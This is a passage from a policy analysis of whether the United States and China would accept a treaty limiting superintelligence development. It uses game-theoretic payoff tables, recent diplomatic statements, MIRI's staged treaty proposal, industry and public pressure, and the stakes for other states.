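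Two of the RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, would rather make sabotage less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to reduce the temptation to attack it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience might calm a race between two states that each fear losing, but it conflicts with both MAIM and the MIRI draft, which rely on outsiders being able to disable data centres as a last resort.

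## Whether the leading AI states would accept such a treaty

Nobody could force the United States or China to join a treaty, so each would have to prefer it to continuing the AI race. Each country's preference would depend heavily on how likely its leaders think the winner is to lose control of its AI. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much this belief affects the decision.

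### Two models of the race

Suppose two equally matched states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The tables below use illustrative payoffs. As in the earlier calculation about cheating, a system under control counts as 100 and a catastrophe as −1,000. A state gets −200 if its rival gets a controllable system first. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if both hold back, each gets zero.

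A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% faces these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −208 |
| Build | 89 | −59.5 |

Building gives the better result in both columns, so both states build and end up at −59.5, although both would have been better off if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the government puts the chance at 10%, the payoffs change:

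| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −280 |
| Build | −10 | −145 |

Now a state does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. If its rival were building, it would build as well, because the catastrophe could happen anyway and it would rather win than lose. This game is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare.

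If *p* is the chance of losing control, building while the rival holds back is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. This value is negative when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threshold would be about 1% for a government that valued a catastrophe at −10,000.

Inspections alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government certain of its rival's compliance would gain 89 by building, so the treaty would have to threaten it with a larger penalty. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to give each state enough confidence that the other is holding back:

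| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence in the rival's restraint that a state needs before holding back |
|---|---|
| 1% | no level is enough |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 14% |

A state that puts the risk just above the threshold needs more confidence that its rivals have no hidden clusters than any published search method can provide. A state that put the risk at 50% would hold back on much weaker assurances.

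Both governments have to believe the risk is serious. If Beijing put the risk at 10% and Washington at 1%, Washington would build whatever Beijing did. Beijing would know this and build as well, even though it expected the result to be terrible.

The model leaves out the possibility that states in a race may take fewer safety precautions, which favours restraint. If a government thought that racing its rival would raise the risk from 10% to more than 24%, then by the same arithmetic it would do better to stay out, even while the rival kept building.

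Real rivals are rarely so evenly matched. Daley points out that a government expecting a large and lasting lead has no incentive to agree even to advance notice of big training runs, because the warning would weaken its advantage. Only the state that was behind would welcome such notice. In the model, if the risk is 1%, a state with more than a 70% chance of winning would rather race than sign a treaty that both sides obeyed. At a 10% risk, even a state certain to win would prefer the treaty.

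Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last, and when the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. He also notes that some Cold War agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. An AI race lacks that basis if one side expects to win it permanently.

### What the two governments have said

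Neither government has published an estimate of the risk, but Trump's public remarks suggest that he thinks the risk is low and the prize is large. In September 2026 he dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has negotiated with China on AI, said the same day that the United States was obviously ahead and had to stay ahead. A government with these beliefs fits the role of the confident leader in Daley's argument.

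China's leaders talk more about control, but they reject a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their development of more capable models. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

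Chinese advisers took a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those are close to the systems that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent, so Gao objects to slowing other AI development along with them. A rule this narrow would be difficult to apply because, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University pointed out, developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits.

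### What they have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They agreed on its purpose in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, which said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, though the two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

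Before the next US-China meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two governments are unlikely to agree on restraint while they disagree about the danger, and shared testing methods might give them the same evidence about it.

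Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In his summit speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, but his speech seems to rule out an international inspectorate.

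The main result of the meeting was an understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nor has either explained which actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The understanding limits how armies use AI but not what companies or governments build, so a state could fully comply while developing superintelligence.

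By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel had started. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent described that meeting mainly in terms of trade, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

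### Why a hotline is not arms control

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the September steps as confidence-building measures. They are meant to keep an accident from turning into a war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, for instance, Washington would have a way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The steps do not restrict either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or provide for verification or enforcement.

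Such measures can work between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1987 agreement added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the unofficial US–China expert dialogue on AI to mutual interest rather than trust.

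A state can also abandon such measures easily. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that European states had agreed to exchange. The AI channel has a more basic problem, since the two governments have not publicly defined an incident, which might mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a stock market crash. Gong Ke, another speaker in Hong Kong, said that the two sides should first agree on definitions and then decide which incidents each must report.

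Vague wording undid an earlier agreement between the United States and China. In 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, each country promised not to hack the other's trade secrets with the intent of giving its own companies an advantage. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An AI treaty that banned projects based on their purpose would depend on the same kind of judgement, which is another reason to prefer limits that inspectors can measure.

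Conditions for treaties in general are poor. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT's review conference ended that year with no agreed document. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild Cold War arms control among three nuclear powers with so many unresolved disputes. It sees more promise in agreements on the use of AI around nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use those weapons. But neither side had to give up anything it wanted, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether either would give up its most valuable AI projects.

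### The staged path to a treaty

Washington and Beijing have begun the second step in MIRI's proposed sequence:

| Step in MIRI's sequence | Position in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure | no public agreement | any promise by either government |
| Open secure channels between officials | agreed in September | definitions, and confirmation that the channel works |
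| Notify each other of major training runs | no public agreement | a size above which a run counts as major, and a way to check |
| Negotiate limits | both governments oppose a slowdown | a shared belief that the danger justifies one |

Experts from the United States and China have proposed something close to the first step. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises recommendations that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published shortly before the September summit. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.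 He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two militaries don't use the same phrase for different practices.

These proposals are narrower than the step in MIRI's sequence. Sisson's rule would still allow an AI-enabled attack on a power grid if a human ordered it. Neither expert proposes a register of chips, an inspectorate or limits on training, and neither government has endorsed the recommendations. The proposals are still a useful test. If Washington and Beijing can't agree to keep autonomous software away from each other's nuclear command systems, they are very unlikely to agree on anything that requires them to give up more.

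The sequence begins to lead towards a treaty when the two governments notify each other of training runs. Both would have to define a training run and collect reports from their companies, and each could check whether the other's reports matched its own intelligence. But Daley thinks a confident leader would refuse this bargain.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The same belief makes limits less attractive to him. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

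A gradual approach may also be too slow. Nine years passed between the 1963 hotline and the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take about a day and a half to train on one H100.

### Pressure from industry and voters

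Industry leaders now ask for restraint more openly than they did a year ago, though few ask for a treaty. Amodei's September essay proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. He said he wanted to keep development at a manageable pace, not halt it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In later essays that Kanchwala describes, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Both he and Altman said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman added that this had been a real competitive disadvantage.

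Companies might want governments to act partly because a firm that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas a rule that applies to all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. A treaty would extend such a rule to foreign competitors. But company leaders also benefit from appearing responsible, and a rule written around today's largest developers could keep new ones out. Gong Ke raised a similar objection in Hong Kong, saying that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI.

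The speed limit is a more promising basis for agreement than a general slowdown. It overlaps with Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals, so an American executive and a Chinese government adviser have independently singled out similar dangers. Inspectors would find the limit very hard to check, because AI research by AI systems leaves little trace outside the laboratory. Even so, the two governments would probably find it easier to start from a danger they both recognise than from a FLOP limit whose purpose Beijing distrusts.

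A few American politicians want much more. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the sabotage strategy described earlier, published an essay on losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, has argued more modestly that Washington and Beijing should help create time to deal with the risks. A Democratic president might take up either idea after the 2028 election, but on MIRI's own estimates, that wait is several times as long as Chinese developers need to pass today's American frontier.

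Public opinion would not prevent such a treaty. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe, or that nobody should develop it at all. The institute campaigns for such a ban, but Gallup found similar views that year: 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. A comparable majority in Gallup's survey also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Many voters evidently want both safety and the lead, and pollsters can learn little about which they would give up until a government makes them choose. Opinion polls in China are an even poorer guide to what its government would accept.

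The US government has so far responded to this pressure with voluntary measures. The Associated Press reported in September that leading technology companies had signed a White House accord to police themselves. If the companies keep their word, the accord could help develop the auditing practices that a treaty would need. But it binds no government, and a company can leave it without breaking any law. It might also weaken the case for legislation by making the problem seem already dealt with.

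### What other states would gain or lose

A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need other countries to supply its chips, host some of its data centres and refuse shelter to violators. Their interests differ widely:

| State or group | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | a possible role as hosts for monitored data centres | slower growth in an industry they have invested in heavily |
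| India | a halt to a race it is not winning | the option of building its own frontier models |
| Europe | less risk from a race it cannot control | lasting dependence on American models, and lost sales for ASML |
| Russia | a freeze on two stronger rivals | foreign inspections of secret sites |
| Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | less danger of a conflict over chips | lost sales of chips, memory and equipment |

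The chip-making economies would have the most to lose commercially and the most bargaining power. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, has brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue since 2024. Under the MIRI draft, chipmakers could keep selling to monitored facilities, but a ban on research into better chips would end the regular improvements that give customers a reason to replace old ones. Inspectors would also need the chipmakers' records to count new chips, so the governments of these economies could reasonably demand compensation before opening the factories to inspection.

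Russia has few advanced chips to give up, and a treaty would stop its rivals from pulling further ahead. But its record as a treaty partner is discouraging. Under the MIRI draft, it would also lack the veto on the Executive Council that it has on the UN Security Council, so it would have to accept inspections ordered by two other powers.

The United States is organising its partners into a group that excludes China. In November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, it and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. VOA (2026) lists the others as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, are not among them. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman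 said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

The customs checks and shared intelligence that these countries develop could later help a treaty body track chips. But the countries now use them to keep China behind, and Beijing would have to believe that this purpose had changed before it trusted the same officials to run a neutral register. The declaration may also make a treaty less urgent for Washington, since it offers some of the benefits of non-proliferation without restricting the United States.

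A treaty could compensate other states by giving them access to the AI it permits, which is much cheaper to share than the civilian reactors in the NPT bargain. A coalition could easily afford to devote 1% of the world's AI chips to this. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's R1, those chips could produce more than 6,000 tokens (several pages of text) a day for every person in India.

Recipients would have to trust that access would continue. In June 2026, the United States temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's models, so other governments have evidence that Washington can cut off a service they rely on. Access would be worth more if recipients held the weights and chips in their own monitored data centres. This would create more sites to inspect and more copies of the weights to guard, but it would prevent one supplier from threatening to withdraw access.

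Even reliable access would not satisfy a state that wants a share of the power. India refused to join the NPT partly because it objected to the treaty's two permanent classes of member. It built nuclear weapons, and in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted it from their usual ban on nuclear trade with non-members. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would hold the only vetoes, keep most of the world's AI chips and continue to run the best existing models. Indian or French officials could fairly say that the treaty would legally protect the two countries' lead.

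Whether a country has good reason to refuse a treaty that would freeze the current ranking depends on what would happen without one. A freeze would hurt a country that expects to catch up, and China could make this complaint about the American lead too. Most countries, however, are falling further behind each year and would gain from a freeze, even if they resent the ranking. The gap in models is also easier to close than the gap in hardware, because open models narrow it, while no treaty proposal would redistribute chips.

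The Montreal Protocol offers a way to meet part of this objection. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer ones replace the banned chemicals. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and industrialised countries got equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and a decision needed a majority of each group. An AI treaty could similarly let other members vote on who receives computing capacity, while the United States and China kept their vetoes over training limits. The precedent is weaker for those two powers, because chemical companies already had substitutes in development by 1990, and no government thought refrigerants would determine which country dominated the next century.
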